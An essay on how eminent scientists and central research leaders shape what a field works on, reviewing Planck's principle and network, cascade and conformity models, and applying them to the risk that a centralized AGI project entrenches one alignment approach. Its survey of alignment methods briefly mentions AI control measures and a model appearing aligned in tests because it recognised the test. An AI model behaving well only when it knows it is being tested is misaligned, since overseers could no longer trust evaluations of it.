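# Influential scientists, hub-centered research networks and the suppression of alternative approaches

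## Scientific influence, hubs and the alignment question

In most fields, a small number of researchers and institutions produce the work that others read, sit on the panels that award grants, and train the people who later run laboratories. Sociologists, philosophers and economists who study science have asked how this concentration affects a field. It may spread good ideas faster, but may also keep a field committed to its leaders' ideas longer than the evidence warrants.

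The same question arises for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Suppose a single organization builds it, as would happen under proposals for a national or international project, and one scientific leadership decides who works on what and how much computing power they get. That leadership will have a preferred approach to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. If a better approach exists or turns up later, how hard would it be for that approach to replace the preferred one?

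Most of the evidence concerns ordinary science, so the answer to the alignment question depends on how closely a project director resembles an eminent professor. Both are hubs, meaning people or bodies with far more connections or influence than other members of a research community. The professor is a star scientist, eminent by output, citations, funding or honours. The director may or may not be a star scientist, but has powers professors lack.

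### Four channels of influence

The simplest source of a hub's influence on a field is that everybody sees its results. When an eminent scientist publishes, the whole field reads the paper, while a result from an obscure laboratory may reach a dozen people. The extreme case is a star network, in which one central member is linked to all the others, and they are linked only to the centre. Members at the edge learn of each other's findings only if the central member passes them on. Both sound and misleading results travel fast through such a network, even if everyone judges them purely on their evidence.

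People defer to a hub's opinions as well as reading its data. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, the philosopher Zollman describes a simple model of this deference called linear pooling, in which each person repeatedly replaces their estimate with an average of the estimates around them. Because of this repetition, they count the same opinions several times, and they over-count well-connected people most.

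In a star network of ten people, nine hear only the tenth, who hears all of them. Suppose everyone repeatedly averages their own estimate with those they hear, giving each equal weight, until they all agree. Each person's weight in the consensus is then proportional to the number of people they listen to, including themselves, which is ten for the centre and two for each of the others. These add up to 28, so the centre's first guess makes up 10/28 of the consensus, or about 36 percent, compared with 7 percent for each of the others. If all ten had the same number of connections, each would have a weight of 10 percent, so the centre gains influence from its position even if it knows no more than the others.

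Groups in laboratory experiments behave somewhat like this. Zollman cites two experiments, by Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015) and by Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in which group estimates leaned towards the first guesses of the better-connected participants. In a third, by Corazzini and colleagues (2012), people again failed to discount repeated information, but linear pooling could not explain how the groups as a whole behaved. The extra weight given to well-connected members is not always a fault. In the models, groups whose members are equally reliable do best with equal connections, but groups whose members vary in reliability do best when the more reliable members have more connections. A star scientist who earned the position by being right seems to fit the second case, provided that their past record is relevant to the new question.

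Deference can mislead a group even when everyone in it reasons well. Economists show this with models of information cascades. People guess in turn whether a bag holds more red or more blue marbles. Each person privately draws three marbles and hears the earlier guesses, but never sees the earlier draws. If the first three people all say red and the fourth draws two blue and one red, the fourth does best to say red too. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which is enough to balance or outweigh the fourth person's draw, and the second and third guesses add a little more evidence for red. Everyone after them reasons similarly, so the group never learns about the blue marbles they drew. Zollman reports that experiments largely confirm that groups waste information in this way, although some individuals trust their own draw, which helps those who guess after them. A research leader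 who announces a view before the staff have reported theirs puts the staff in the fourth person's position.

Scientists also gain influence through recognition and money, which tend to go to those who already have them. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), a study of biomedical subfields that had lost a star scientist, describes publications, citations and funding as extremely skewed across individuals. It also notes that academic life scientists in the United States get most of their funding from one agency, the National Institutes of Health. Anyone who influences that agency's review panels therefore has some influence over what research the rest of the field can afford to do.

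The last channel is command. An academic star can give orders to hardly anyone outside their own laboratory. A rival at another university needs no permission to work on a competing idea, and can try a different funder or journal if the first rejects it. Stars therefore mostly have the first three channels, while a project director has all four. The director's results circulate to everyone inside the project, the staff know the director's opinions, promotions and credit depend on the director's judgement, and the director can assign people and computing power. If the project has most of the relevant hardware, a dissenter who leaves also loses the means of testing the rival idea.

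### How a rival approach can disappear

None of this is suppression by itself. An approach can disappear from a field for several reasons, and only some of them are grounds for criticizing the hub.

In deterrence, nobody excludes a young researcher, but she picks another topic because she expects to lose any public argument with the most famous person in the field. In gatekeeping, somebody uses control over funds, journals, jobs or equipment to keep a rival idea out. In prohibition, the person in charge orders staff to stop work on an approach, and they comply or leave. Azoulay and colleagues attribute most of what they saw in biomedicine to deterrence. However, a university field offers little opportunity for prohibition, so its rarity there doesn't show how common it would be in a directed project.

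Researchers may also abandon an approach because they tried it and it did worse than the alternatives. This can look like suppression, since in both cases nobody works on the idea any more, but the two leave different records. An approach that lost on the evidence leaves a record of failed tests. Gatekeeping leaves rejected proposals and papers, and prohibition usually leaves an instruction that somebody remembers. Deterrence is the hardest to document because the people deterred never applied for anything.

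Motives are also often mixed. A reviewer who turns down a rival's proposal may be protecting her own programme, or she may have judged correctly that the idea won't work. One useful test is whether she would have accepted the same evidence from an ally. This test tends to fail when an approach is prohibited, because nobody is allowed to produce results with it, and the lack of results then looks like a good reason for the ban. Entrenchment can sustain itself this way. The position of an approach's backers keeps it going after the evidence has stopped favouring it, and also limits what new evidence anyone can gather.

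### Planck's principle and its early tests

Max Planck, the German physicist who founded quantum theory, thought that scientists rarely give up a view they have long defended. He wrote in his autobiography that "a new scientific truth does not triumph by convincing its opponents", but because they eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. This idea, which others have shortened to "science advances one funeral at a time", is now called Planck's principle.

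Planck's principle conflates three processes that can raise support for a theory: opponents leave, supporters arrive, and people change their minds. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, separate them with the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to divide a change into its components. Suppose, as an invented example, that a field has 100 researchers, 30 of whom accept a new theory. Over ten years, 20 people leave, including 2 supporters, and 20 arrive, including 14 supporters. Of the 80 who stay, 4 convert. Support rises from 30 to 46. If the leavers had been typical of the field, 6 of them would have been supporters, so departures account for 6 − 2 = 4 points of the rise. Typical newcomers would also have included 6 supporters, so arrivals account for 14 − 6 = 8. Conversions account for the remaining 4, a figure that should be close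 to zero on a strict reading of Planck.

When Sobchuk and Beheim applied the method to 23,162 works of English-language fiction from 1850 to 1940, they found that topics shifted more through turnover among authors than through changes in individual authors' interests. Arrivals mattered almost twice as much as departures. Fiction isn't tested by experiment, though, and early tests of Planck's principle in science mostly went against it.

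Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) studied how British scientists received Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Those who still did not accept evolution after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it earlier, as Planck would have expected. But they were a small minority, and among the other scientists, age had no bearing on how quickly they accepted it. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, describes research that tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence on their acceptance of evolution. Azoulay and colleagues cite Hull, Tessner and Diamond, along with Gorham (1991) and Levin, Stephan and Walker (1995), when they write that tests have given little support to the idea that established scientists accept new paradigms more slowly than novices.

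In geology, the pattern was nearly the reverse of what the principle predicts. Peter Messeri (1988) read the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to date when each accepted that the continents shift, a view that became plate tectonics. Until the mid-1960s, while most of the profession still rejected the idea, the few who accepted it were much further into their careers than those who did not, by an average of nineteen years for adopters up to 1963. Younger scientists became more likely than older ones to accept the theory only after evidence from 1966 and 1967 had made it respectable. Sobchuk and Beheim suggest that senior scientists moved first because job security made it safer for them to hold an unorthodox opinion. The cognitive scientist Mercier uses the reception of plate tectonics, Darwin's work and Lavoisier's chemistry to argue that the vast majority of scientists change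 their minds when the arguments are good.

Some evidence supports Planck's view. Bhattacharya and Packalen traced when new terms first appeared in biomedical papers and found, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, that scientists earlier in their careers were on average more likely to try newer ideas. However, trying a new idea isn't the same as abandoning an old theory, and a young scientist may have no old theory to abandon.

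The early tests are good evidence against the claim that ageing scientists can hold back a theory once the case for it has become overwhelming. They bear less directly on hubs, because they measured age and most old scientists are not hubs. They also followed only theories that won, so they would miss any good idea that a powerful figure stopped before it gathered support. Azoulay and colleagues argue that revolutions are rare and that scientists have much to lose by resisting one once it arrives. They expect personal influence to matter in the ordinary work between revolutions, where no self-evident truth settles disputes and scientists compete to have their own ideas prevail.

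### Alignment approaches in 2026

Alignment research is closer to that second condition. Developers and academics pursue several research programmes at once, each with its own methods and standards of success.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then train the first to give answers that the second scores highly. In constitutional training, developers write principles and have an AI system judge answers against them, which replaces much of the human rating. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise work that is too long or difficult for a person to check unaided, for example by having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to understand a network's internal computations, hoping to find deception or unwanted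 aims that don't show in its outputs. AI control researchers assume that a system may be misaligned despite efforts to align it, and they design monitoring, restricted permissions and human review to prevent serious harm even if it is. A smaller group works on mathematical theories of agency or on proofs that a system will stay within a stated specification.

Nobody can yet rank these approaches with confidence. Researchers test them on current systems, but they have to work on more capable ones, and a method may work well until the model becomes more capable than the people or tools that supervise it. Good behaviour in a test is also ambiguous, because the model may be aligned or may have recognised the test. The approaches also have different aims. A year of interpretability research might improve no measure of a model's conduct and still turn out to be what was needed, and AI control could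 succeed completely without making any system better aligned. A leader can therefore favour one approach in good faith for a long time, and a critic will struggle to point to a result that should have changed the leader's mind.

### Natural experiments and difference-in-differences

Ideally, researchers would measure a hub's effect on a field by removing some hubs at random and observing the results. Since they can't, they look for natural experiments, which are events outside their control that affect one group but not a comparable one, roughly as if the affected group had been chosen at random. The sudden death of a star scientist can serve as one. Retirement is less suitable because a star may retire when a field has run out of new ideas, and the decline that follows would then look like an effect of the retirement.

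Researchers usually estimate the effect of a star scientist's death with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that outsiders published 40 papers a year in a subfield before its star died and 55 a year afterwards. The death can't account for the whole rise of 15, since science as a whole was growing. So the analyst finds a similar subfield whose star lived on, where outsiders' papers rose from 38 to 44 a year over the same period. The estimated effect of the death is the difference between the two rises, (55 − 40) − (44 − 38) = 9 papers a year.

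The estimate is valid only if the two subfields would have grown by the same amount without the death. Analysts can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the two grew similarly in the years before. A long illness weakens the design, because rivals may enter the subfield and collaborators may leave while the star is still alive. A death also ends several kinds of influence at once, because the star stops publishing, voicing opinions and sitting on panels. To separate their effects, analysts have to compare different stars. If gatekeeping had kept outsiders away, for instance, more of them should enter after the death of a star who controlled grants or a journal than after the death of one who was only famous.

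## Network models with one central researcher

When a star scientist dies, several kinds of influence end at once, but formal models can separate them. A modeller can invent a community whose central researcher controls no money or jobs and whose only advantage is that everyone sees their results. The modeller can then compare it with a community in which everyone hears the central researcher's opinion instead. These communities are imaginary and very simple, but they show how much damage attention to one researcher can do even when nobody tries to suppress alternatives.

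### Theory choice as a bandit problem

Modellers who study shared evidence usually treat the choice between two theories as a two-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler knows how often one machine pays out, but can learn about a second machine only by playing it. Similarly, a researcher may know how well an established method works but not whether a new one is better or worse. In the model, each researcher uses whichever method she currently thinks is better. She then updates her beliefs from her own results and those of the colleagues she is linked to, using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. If everyone goes back to the established method when the new one is actually better, nobody produces more evidence about the new one and the community never discovers its mistake.

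Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives an example with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, whose credences that a new treatment is better than the old one are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only C and D think it more likely than not, so only they try it. The treatment is in fact better, but both get discouraging results. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of the treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. D, the most optimistic, started with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or 1.94, which the two results reduce to 1.94 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.86, a probability of 0.46. A, B and C end up at 0.18, 0.30 and 0.32. All four now prefer the old treatment, so they permanently abandon the better one. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or about one in six.

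Hearing about C's result kept D from running another experiment that might have corrected the error, though nobody in this example reasons badly or defers to anyone. On her own evidence alone, her credence would have fallen only to 0.56, and she would have run the experiment.

### The royal family

In *Learning from Neighbors*, Bala and Goyal (1993), the economists who introduced this model, studied very large communities. They imagined an infinitely long line of researchers, each of whom sees only the results of the person on either side. They then added a "royal family", a few researchers whom everyone observes.

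To put numbers on their example, suppose the new method succeeds 60 percent of the time if it is the better one and 40 percent if it is the worse, while the old method always succeeds half the time. The new method is in fact better, and everyone starts out mildly in favour of it, with credences between 0.5 and 0.69, so they all try it in the first round. The chance that all five royals fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. If they do, everyone sees those five failures. An ordinary researcher sees at most three successes, her own and her two neighbours'. She therefore sees at least two more failures than successes, which is enough to push any credence in that range below one half. Everyone gives up the method in the second round, even though most of the infinitely many people who just tried it succeeded.

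Without the royals, the line is certain to settle on the better method. Bala and Goyal's proof depends on researchers who have no neighbours in common. Each has some chance, say 10 percent, of never meeting a run of results bad enough to make her give up the method. With 50 such researchers, the chance that all of them give up is at most 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half a percent, and in an infinite line it falls to zero. One persistent researcher is enough, because her neighbours see that her method works, adopt it and pass the news along. With a royal family, any two researchers have the royals as common neighbours, so the same run of bad results can make everyone give up together.

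The result also depends on everyone starting with similar beliefs. Bala and Goyal found that even a community with a royal family can learn the truth if its members' initial beliefs vary enough that every option has some supporters who are almost certain it is the best. These supporters keep trying their option through a run of failures that would discourage anyone else.

The researchers in this model are shortsighted, in that they never try a method just to learn from it and they infer nothing from what their colleagues choose to work on. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015), in *Supplement to "Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks"*, examined people who plan ahead, in a related model where everyone starts with a private clue and sees only the choices of the people they are linked to. A royal family can still prevent the group from learning the truth.

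Their other example, the "mad king", has no counterpart among shortsighted people. A king has links to a small court, to a regent who hears from a large bureaucracy, and to a vast public whose members have no other links. If the public shared its clues, the group would almost certainly find the right answer. However, the king threatens to stop sharing what he knows if anyone gives an answer he doesn't want in the first two rounds. Members of the public want to learn what the court and the bureaucracy think, so they all give the answer he wants and keep their clues to themselves. The group then follows the bureaucracy, which is probably right but may be wrong, however large the public is. This is only one possible outcome on that network, and Mossel and colleagues built the example to show that such a failure can happen, not that it usually does. The only punishment it requires is losing access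 to a well-informed person.

### Rings, wheels and complete networks

Any finite research community can have enough bad luck to give up on a good method. Zollman ran computer simulations to see how often this happened in communities of up to about ten people. He compared a ring, in which each member has links to two neighbours; a wheel, which adds a central member with links to everyone; and a complete network, in which everyone sees everyone's results. The new method was always better than the old one, and the simulated researchers started with random credences. A run ended when all of them had gone back to the old method or when all were more than 99.99 percent sure of the new one.

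At every size, over 10,000 runs, the ring found the better method more often than the wheel did, and the wheel more often than the complete network. The complete network was the fastest and the ring the slowest. The reliability results complicate the lesson of the royal family. Adding a hub to a ring made the community less reliable, as Bala and Goyal would have predicted, but giving everyone else as many links as the hub made it even less reliable. The wheel seems to have done worse than the ring because of its extra links, not because one person had most of them.

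Zollman simulated every possible network of three to six members. In the six-person networks, the best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist, and denser networks failed more often. Inequality in the number of links per member, which a hub creates, did not correlate with success.

He traced the difference to inertia. After a run of disappointing results, about four times as many people changed methods in the complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. When only one person was still using the better method, that person was almost three times as likely to abandon it in the next round if the network was complete. In a sparse network, a string of bad results reaches fewer people and so does less harm.

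Four of the five most accurate six-person networks were minimally connected, meaning that removing any link would split them in two. The star network is one of six ways to connect six people minimally. Two of the six missed the top five, so the result doesn't show that a single hub is harmless, let alone ideal. Density can't be used to tell which of the six are better, because all of them have exactly five links.

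The example of the four medical researchers shows why the answer might depend on who is at the centre. In a star network, they see only their own results and those of their direct contacts. If C or D is at the centre, C and D see each other's bad results and both give up, so the treatment is lost, just as in the complete network. If A or B is at the centre, D never hears about C's failure and carries on. A hub who has not tried the new idea keeps those who have from seeing each other's results, while one who tries it early and has bad luck discourages everyone. If the hub forwards every member's results to all the others, as research leaders often do, the star network becomes a complete one.

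### When people average opinions

Centrality itself causes the harm when people share opinions instead of data. The standard model of opinion sharing is the linear pooling described earlier, often named after the statistician Morris DeGroot.

The earlier star network calculation used the rule that a person's influence is proportional to her number of links plus one. This rule holds in any network where links are mutual and each person gives equal weight to herself and each of her contacts. If each member starts with one unit of influence for each link and one more for herself, someone with four links has five units. She divides them equally among herself and her four contacts, so each gets one. Everyone therefore receives one unit from each contact and one from themselves, which is the amount they started with. Since another round of averaging leaves these shares unchanged, they are the shares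 in the final consensus.

Unequal influence reduces the effective number of independent opinions in a group's average. If everyone's first guess is equally reliable and their errors are unrelated, a weighted average is as accurate as a simple average of 1/(sum of squared weights) guesses, where the weights sum to 1. In a star network of 100 people, the centre has 100 units of influence and each of the others has 2, for a total of 298. The weighted average is therefore as accurate as a simple average of 298² / (100² + 99 × 2²), or about 8.5, independent guesses. In a wheel network of the same size, the other members have 4 units each, and the equivalent number is about 21.

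| Network | Members | Largest share of the consensus held by one member | Equivalent independent opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 10 | 36% | 5.8 |
| Star | 100 | 34% | 8.5 |
| Wheel | 10 | 22% | 8.7 |
| Wheel | 100 | 20% | 21.2 |
| Ring or complete | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| Ring or complete | 100 | 1% | 100 |

Adding 90 people to the star network improves its accuracy by the equivalent of fewer than three independent opinions. However large the network grows, its consensus is never as accurate as nine independent opinions, because the centre's share of influence never falls below a third. For the wheel network, the limit is 25 independent opinions.

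Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, proved more generally that as a society grows, its consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. Where links are mutual and members pay equal attention to each of their contacts, the only obstacle is a member who keeps a fixed fraction of all the links, as the centre of a star or wheel network does. In more general networks, a small group can also keep the consensus from approaching the truth if everyone pays it some attention, even indirectly. A research leader whose views reach most people through their supervisors would be an example. Golub and Jackson also note that how quickly a group reaches consensus is unrelated to whether the consensus is right, so the trade-off Zollman found between speed and reliability doesn't carry over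 to their model.

These calculations assume that the hub knows no more than anyone else, but eminent scientists often do know more. Even so, the hub has to know much more to make up for its extra weight in the consensus. In a star network of ten researchers, the consensus is more accurate than an equal average only if the variance of the hub's errors is less than about three eighths of everyone else's. In a network of 100, it has to be less than about a twentieth.

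People may also judge their sources more carefully than the averaging rule assumes. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) presents a model without fixed updating rules, in which a person's influence depends much more on the quality of their information than on how many neighbours they have. If scientists behave like that, a poorly informed hub will have less influence than its number of links suggests.

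*Learning in Networks* (Choi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people made a guess from private information, then revised it repeatedly after seeing their neighbours' guesses. A network with a royal family was more likely than the other large networks tested to sustain a wrong consensus, as would be expected if people repeatedly averaged their guesses with their neighbours'.

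### When researchers want to use the same method

A hub can help an inferior method become dominant even if everyone knows exactly how good each method is. This happens when people benefit from using what their colleagues use, as with shared software, file formats or benchmarks. In *The Network Dynamics of Social and Technological Conventions*, Becker (2020) simulated communities of 1,000 members with an average of about 20 links each. Every member started with a different method of randomly chosen quality, then switched whenever another method offered a better return, given how many of their neighbours used it. Occasionally, members copied a random neighbour by mistake. A method disappeared once nobody used it, so a community could be left with a poor one.

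The community settled on the best method in about 70 percent of runs when everyone had the same number of links, but in only about 15 percent in the most centralized networks. Methods from well-connected members won more often than the number of such members would predict, and winning methods from the centre had lower average payoffs than winning methods from the edge. A poorly connected member's method had to be much better than its rivals to overcome their early popularity, while a central member's method was popular almost from the start.

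The effect of centralization also depended on the number of competing methods. With two methods, the most centralized networks picked the better one 96 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the least centralized. With ten, the most centralized networks succeeded in less than 80 percent of runs, while decentralized ones almost always succeeded. A hub may therefore matter more in a young field with many competing approaches than later, when only two remain.

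In Becker's model, complete networks were both the fastest and the most successful, the opposite of Zollman's finding about reliability. This is because Becker's researchers know how good a method is as soon as they see someone using it. If they can see every method, they pick the best one immediately, before any has become popular. The result gives little reassurance about a field like alignment research, where nobody can yet rank the approaches with confidence. The advantage of central members seems more likely to apply there, since it requires only that people gain from matching their colleagues.

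### How hard the problem has to be

A serious objection to Zollman's case for sparse networks is that the two methods in his simulations differed very little. The old method succeeded 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent, and the researchers were trying to work out whether the new method's rate was 50.1 or 49.9 percent. In a batch of 1,000 trials, the expected number of successes is 501 at the higher rate and 499 at the lower, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 16 either way. A single batch is therefore very weak evidence, and a few unlucky ones can mislead everyone.

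*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with easier problems, comparing rings with complete networks. For groups of ten, with each member running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was below two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51 percent of the time, and it vanished at 52.5 percent. The advantage also shrank when researchers collected more data per round or when the group was larger. With 100 members and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better method in every run and the complete network did so in 99.12 percent of runs, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the complete network took 20.

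Zollman claimed in 2007 that the ranking of the three networks stayed the same however large the difference between the methods. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the ring do worse than the complete network, so the ring may keep an advantage too small to detect. But they concluded that sparse links help only when the problem is hard, and that we don't know how many real communities face such problems. They also thought it odd to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it. Researchers could instead demand more evidence before dropping a theory, or some could keep working on the less promising one. In simulations by Kummerfeld and Zollman, complete networks did better than rings when members often tried the method that currently looked worse. However, individuals may explore too little when the benefit goes mostly to others.

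In his later survey, Zollman accepts that diversity matters little on easy problems, since people can solve those on their own, but he adds that laboratory experiments support the claim that it matters on hard ones. In several of these experiments, groups searched for a good solution among many, and they sometimes performed better when members could see less of each other's work. Rosenstock and colleagues had cited one such experiment, by Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in which less connected groups seemed to do better on harder searches.

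The objection is a good argument against advising scientists in general to communicate less. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the danger in alignment research, which has several features of a hard problem. Relatively few groups work on each approach, and tests on current systems may hardly distinguish methods that will keep working on more capable systems from those that won't. In the simulations, two methods that are hard to tell apart are also nearly equal in value, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. That need not be true of alignment, where a small difference in today's results could precede a large difference later.

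The case for sparse networks also assumes that everyone is honestly looking for the better method. Rosenstock and colleagues cite Holman and Bruner (2015), who added biased members trying to win the community over to their own view and found that more connected networks did better. If the central researcher has an interest in the outcome, and isn't just unlucky, cutting links between the other researchers may make things worse.

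### Separating data from opinions

Shared evidence and shared opinion need different remedies. Linking everyone to everyone solves the problem in the averaging model, because every opinion then has equal weight. On a hard bandit problem, it makes the problem worse, because everyone reacts to the same unlucky results. The ring is safe in both, but it may be far too slow for a field with a deadline. A better compromise might be to collect everyone's opinion before the central researcher gives theirs, and to let separate groups experiment for some time before they compare results.

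Hiring more researchers offers little protection if they all watch the same few people. The star network never does better than nine independent opinions, and a royal family, a small group that everyone observes, can mislead an infinite line of researchers. Adding researchers helps when everyone's findings count, as in the complete network of 100, which erred in less than 1 percent of runs.

Dissenters matter much more in models where researchers share results than in models where they only average opinions. When people average opinions, one dissenter moves the consensus by no more than her own small share. When they share results, one researcher confident enough to continue with an unpopular method can rescue the whole community, because her evidence accumulates and her neighbours can see it. The others benefit from her experiments rather than from her disagreement. In the bandit models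 she is always free to run these experiments, since no hub can refuse her a grant or reassign her computing power. A director with those powers can stop her experiments, which are the most important protection in these models, while still allowing her to say whatever she likes.

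## Models of conformity and deference to prestige

A researcher may also give up her experiments without being told to, because her colleagues all work on something else or somebody she respects thinks the idea is hopeless. The bandit models leave this out, since everyone in them uses whichever method they think is better. Other modellers have studied people who hear only each other's opinions, who dislike standing apart, or who trust some colleagues more than others.

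### When the most eminent person speaks first

A simpler version of the earlier marble game shows how often an information cascade goes wrong. Two thirds of the marbles in a bag are the same colour, either red or blue, and nobody knows which. People take turns to draw one marble, look at it, put it back and announce which colour they think is in the majority. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced guesses the colour of the marble they drew.

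If the first person says red, the odds that the bag is mostly red are 2 to 1. A second person who draws blue now has even odds and says blue, so the two guesses cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. A second person who draws red says red, which raises the odds to 4 to 1. If the third person then draws blue, the odds are still 2 to 1 for red, so he says red whatever he draws. The fourth person learns nothing from his guess, so she also says red whatever she draws, as does everyone after her. The chance that the first two people are both right is 4/9, and the chance that they are both wrong is 1/9, so one cascade in five is wrong, even with a thousand people in the line. If 101 people showed each other their marbles instead, the majority colour would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

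Now suppose the first speaker is the most eminent person present and deserves her standing because she draws three marbles. Everybody knows this. Her guess is right 20 times out of 27, so if she says red, the odds in favour of red are 20 to 7. If the second person draws blue, the odds halve to 10 to 7, which still favours red. Everyone from the second person on therefore repeats the first speaker's guess, so the group is right only when she is.

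| Marbles the first speaker draws | Chance that her guess is right | Chance that a long line settles on the right colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 80% |
| 3 | 74% | 74% |
| 5 | 79% | 79% |
| 7 | 83% | 83% |

The group does worse when the first speaker knows three times as much as anyone else than when she knows no more than the rest. Letting her go first helps only if she knows about seven times as much. If her reputation is out of date, so that she draws one marble while everyone believes she drew three, the group is right only 67 percent of the time. If nine other people each draw one marble and write down their guesses before anyone speaks, the majority is right 86 percent of the time.

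Zollman notes in his survey that a group in a cascade eventually finds the truth if there is some chance that a member will get evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of earlier guesses. In the laboratory, however, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2010) found that evidence that should have been strong enough to break a cascade did not always do so. Their participants also failed to realise that guesses made late in a cascade carry no information, so they gave too much weight to a long run of agreement.

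### Conformity and the choice of experiments

*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) adds a reward for agreement to the bandit model. Unlike people in a cascade, who want only to be right, the researchers in this model also want to do what their colleagues do. A researcher values a method at the success rate she expects from it, plus an amount k for each neighbour who used it in the last round, minus k for each neighbour who used the other one.

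Switching from the minority method to the majority one therefore gains her 2k for each neighbour by which the majority leads. When k is 0.0005, even nine colleagues who all use the other method matter less to her than one percentage point of expected success, so she mostly follows the evidence. When k is 0.1, a majority of one among her neighbours matters as much as 20 percentage points. In the main simulations, the better method succeeded 55 percent of the time and the worse one 50 percent, so social pressure could easily outweigh the five-point difference.

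In randomly generated networks of ten people, everyone ended up using the better method in 96 percent of runs at the lower value of k, but in only 55 percent at the higher one. Conformity lowers the success rate by changing which experiments people run. A researcher who privately believes in the unpopular method but uses the popular one produces no data on the unpopular one, so her colleagues never see results that might have persuaded them. Everyone in a subgroup can learn from outsiders that another method is better and still keep using the worse one, because each member is waiting for the others to switch.

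Outward agreement is then weak evidence of what people think. When k was 1, all ten researchers used the same method in 99 percent of runs, but all ten believed in it in only about 16 percent. In the other runs with a single method, at least one researcher privately preferred the alternative. A research leader who sees the whole staff working on one approach can't infer that they find it convincing.

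Conforming groups were less likely to find the best method when they had more to choose from. With k at 0.5, groups found the best of three methods 34 percent of the time, the best of four 25 percent and the best of five 19 percent, about as often as if they had picked at random. Groups with no desire to conform found the best of five more than 88 percent of the time. Alignment researchers currently have at least five approaches to choose from.

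The shape of the network made little difference when people cared little about conforming, but a large one when they cared more. With k at 0.1, the ring settled on the better method in 87 percent of runs and the wheel in only 57 percent. (Weatherall and O'Connor (2023) later replaced the charts for this comparison to fix a small error but left the percentages in the text unchanged, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.) The hub did much worse here than in Zollman's simulations of shared evidence, where the wheel's extra links seemed to cause the harm.

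The formula explains why. In a ring, a person at the border between groups using different methods has one neighbour in each group. The social pressures cancel and she sees results from both methods, so she can follow the evidence, and the better method gradually spreads. In a wheel, she is also connected to the hub, whose choice breaks the tie. She does what the hub does unless she thinks the methods differ by more than 20 percentage points. The hub is under pressure from nine neighbours and tends to join whichever method happened to be more popular at the start.

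In a complete network, everyone faces strong pressure from everyone else, and groups again make worse choices than groups in a ring. A clustered network, made of two tightly connected groups with a single link between them, can split permanently, which happened in 25 to 50 percent of runs when k was large enough. The person who links the group with the worse method to the other group learns that the other method is better but doesn't switch, so her own group never sees her try it.

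Weatherall and O'Connor point out that the hub in their model differs from a powerful person. English physicians in the early eighteenth century resisted variolation, a method of immunizing people by giving them a mild case of smallpox. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu had learned of it in Turkey, and even her own physician, who knew it worked, was reluctant to perform it in front of his colleagues. The practice spread quickly among the nobility after Princess Caroline had two of her daughters variolated in 1722. The princess strongly influenced others but felt little pressure from them, a combination the model doesn't include.

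A project director is more like the princess than the hub of the simulated wheel. By the same formula, people at the borders would still copy a hub who was immune to pressure, but the hub could follow the evidence. A community of strong conformists would then do about as well as its hub's judgement allowed. It could adopt a good method faster than the ring would, or keep a bad one for as long as the hub did.

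Several things weaken the effect. Conformity did less harm when the methods differed more, because the data misled groups less often and a wrong choice had worse consequences. If researchers occasionally ignored their colleagues and tried the method they believed in, a good method could recover from an apparent consensus against it. When they did so often in a complete network, strong conformity even helped, because it kept some people on each method for longer. But this depends on people being free to try the unpopular method. Weatherall and O'Connor also cite an experiment by Baron and colleagues (1996) on people who thought a task was important and could earn money for correct answers. They conformed less if the task was easy and more if it was hard, so high stakes alone may not make alignment researchers more independent.

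### When copying pools information

Conformity looks better if people have no other way to combine what they know. In the model in *Social structure and the effects of conformity* (Zollman 2010), each person gets one piece of private information and states an opinion. From then on, everyone adopts the opinion held by most of their neighbours. This often makes them more likely to be right, because a majority can be more reliable than any one of its members. If nine people each have an independent 60 percent chance of being right, the majority has a 73 percent chance, but if each has a 40 percent chance, the majority's chance falls to 27 percent.

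Zollman disagrees with Weatherall and O'Connor less than it appears, because their models make different assumptions. In Zollman's model, people start with some evidence and never get more, so copying spreads that evidence. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, researchers already see each other's data and can keep collecting it, so copying adds little and reduces the number of experiments. These researchers also need not start out leaning towards the truth, which is realistic when an idea is new and most people are sceptical. Conformity therefore seems most useful for spreading what a field already knows and most harmful while the field is still gathering evidence. Zollman also warns reformers that some ways of reducing conformity don't help, even where conformity does harm.

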